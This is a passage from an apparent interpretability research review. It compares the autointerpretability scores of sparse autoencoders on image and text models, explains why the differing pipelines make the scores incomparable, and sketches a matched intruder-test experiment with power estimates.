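Another approach is to compare scores from separate papers. Chiaburu and colleagues set their image version of the autointerpretability score (AIS) beside a text result and say that their SAEs compare favourably. Their scores range from 0.20 to 0.35, depending on which Gemma model generated the explanations. The text score, about 0.15, comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), one of the first studies to score SAE features this way.

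Both tests mix strongly activating examples with random ones, but nearly everything else differs.

| | Image AIS | Text AIS |
|---|---|---|
| Model | DINOv2, 384 entries per vector | Pythia-70M, 512 entries per vector |
| SAE | ReLU, separate encoder and decoder | ReLU, one shared weight matrix |
| Width | 12,288 (32 times the vector size) | 1,024 (twice the vector size) |
| Inputs | Bird photographs | General text |
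| Features scored | 100, chosen for high average activation | 150 |
| Explainer and simulator | One Gemma model for both | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 |
| What the simulator reads | Captions of image cells | The text itself |
| What it predicts | The average over a cell of many patches | The activation on each token |

Only the captions clearly put image features at a disadvantage, because they leave out visual detail. Several other differences favour image features. The photographs all show birds, so an explanation like "green vegetation" can predict a lot just by separating background from bird. The ReLU SAE on DINOv2 has half its features active on any patch, so the simulator mostly has to predict broad differences in activation strength. A sparse text feature, by contrast, may be active on only one word in a passage, and a guess that is off by one token counts as a complete miss.

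Averaging over cells may matter most. Suppose an explanation perfectly predicts the part of the activation that all 16 patches in a cell share, which has a variance of 1, and each patch adds independent, unpredictable variation with a variance of 9. For the same feature and explanation, the correlation would be $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32, when predicting single patches and $1/\sqrt{1 + 9/16}$, or 0.80, when predicting cell averages. The real increase is smaller because neighbouring patches are usually alike, but the text score has no such increase.

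The choice of layer also lowers the text score of 0.15, which is for the last layer. Cunningham and colleagues found that SAE features there were barely better than the alternatives. They suggest that late features may be more complex, or may be easier to explain by their effect on the output, which the explainer wasn't given. Their paper lists scores of 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19 for the first five features in layer 1. These average 0.31, which is well inside the image range, though five features are a tiny sample.

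The comparison isn't stable on the image side either. Chiaburu and colleagues' TopK SAEs average 0.08, about half the text value. Newer text studies also report much higher correlations, such as 0.57 to 0.74 for groups of features in a language-model Matryoshka SAE. Chiaburu and colleagues' table of reference values includes scores of about 0.63 to 0.66 for SAEs on protein models, which is unlikely to mean that amino acids are easier to interpret than birds. According to the subtitle of *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), pipeline choices dominate the variance in autointerpretability scores. An image score of 0.35 and a text score of 0.15 from two such different pipelines are therefore no evidence about whether image features or text features are easier to interpret.

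### Testing separate models under one protocol

None of these studies uses the same test to score an SAE on an image encoder and an SAE on a separate language model. Yan and colleagues come closest, but CLIP's training had already aligned their two encoders. The missing experiment would be fairly simple, apart from matching the two SAEs' sparsity and width.

A direct comparison could use SAEs trained on the patch tokens of DINOv2 and the text tokens of a model like Gemma-2-2B. Paulo and Belrose's intruder test is the best candidate for comparing their features because it needs no explanation, captions or similarity encoder. The text version could stay as it is. In the image version, judges would see whole pictures with the active patches outlined, and the intruder would have an outline of similar size in a random place. Chance accuracy is 20% for both images and text, so the scores would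 be on the same scale.

People and a multimodal model should both take the intruder test on the same features. If the model misses more patterns than people do in images but not in text, its scores can't be used to compare the two media. Each medium also needs its own random dictionary, because an intruder may be easier to spot among similar pictures than among similar passages, even when the feature means nothing. The comparison would then use the gap between the trained SAE's score and the random dictionary's score in each medium.

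The experiment would need more features than most human studies have used. If accuracy varies between features with a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 10-point difference between images and text with 80% power takes about 100 features per medium, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 390. With ten questions per feature, one pair of trained SAEs would require roughly 2,000 answers for the smaller design or 7,800 for the larger, and the random ones would require the same number again. Even the larger design is feasible, since Zimmermann and colleagues collected more than 130,000 responses for their neurons and channels.
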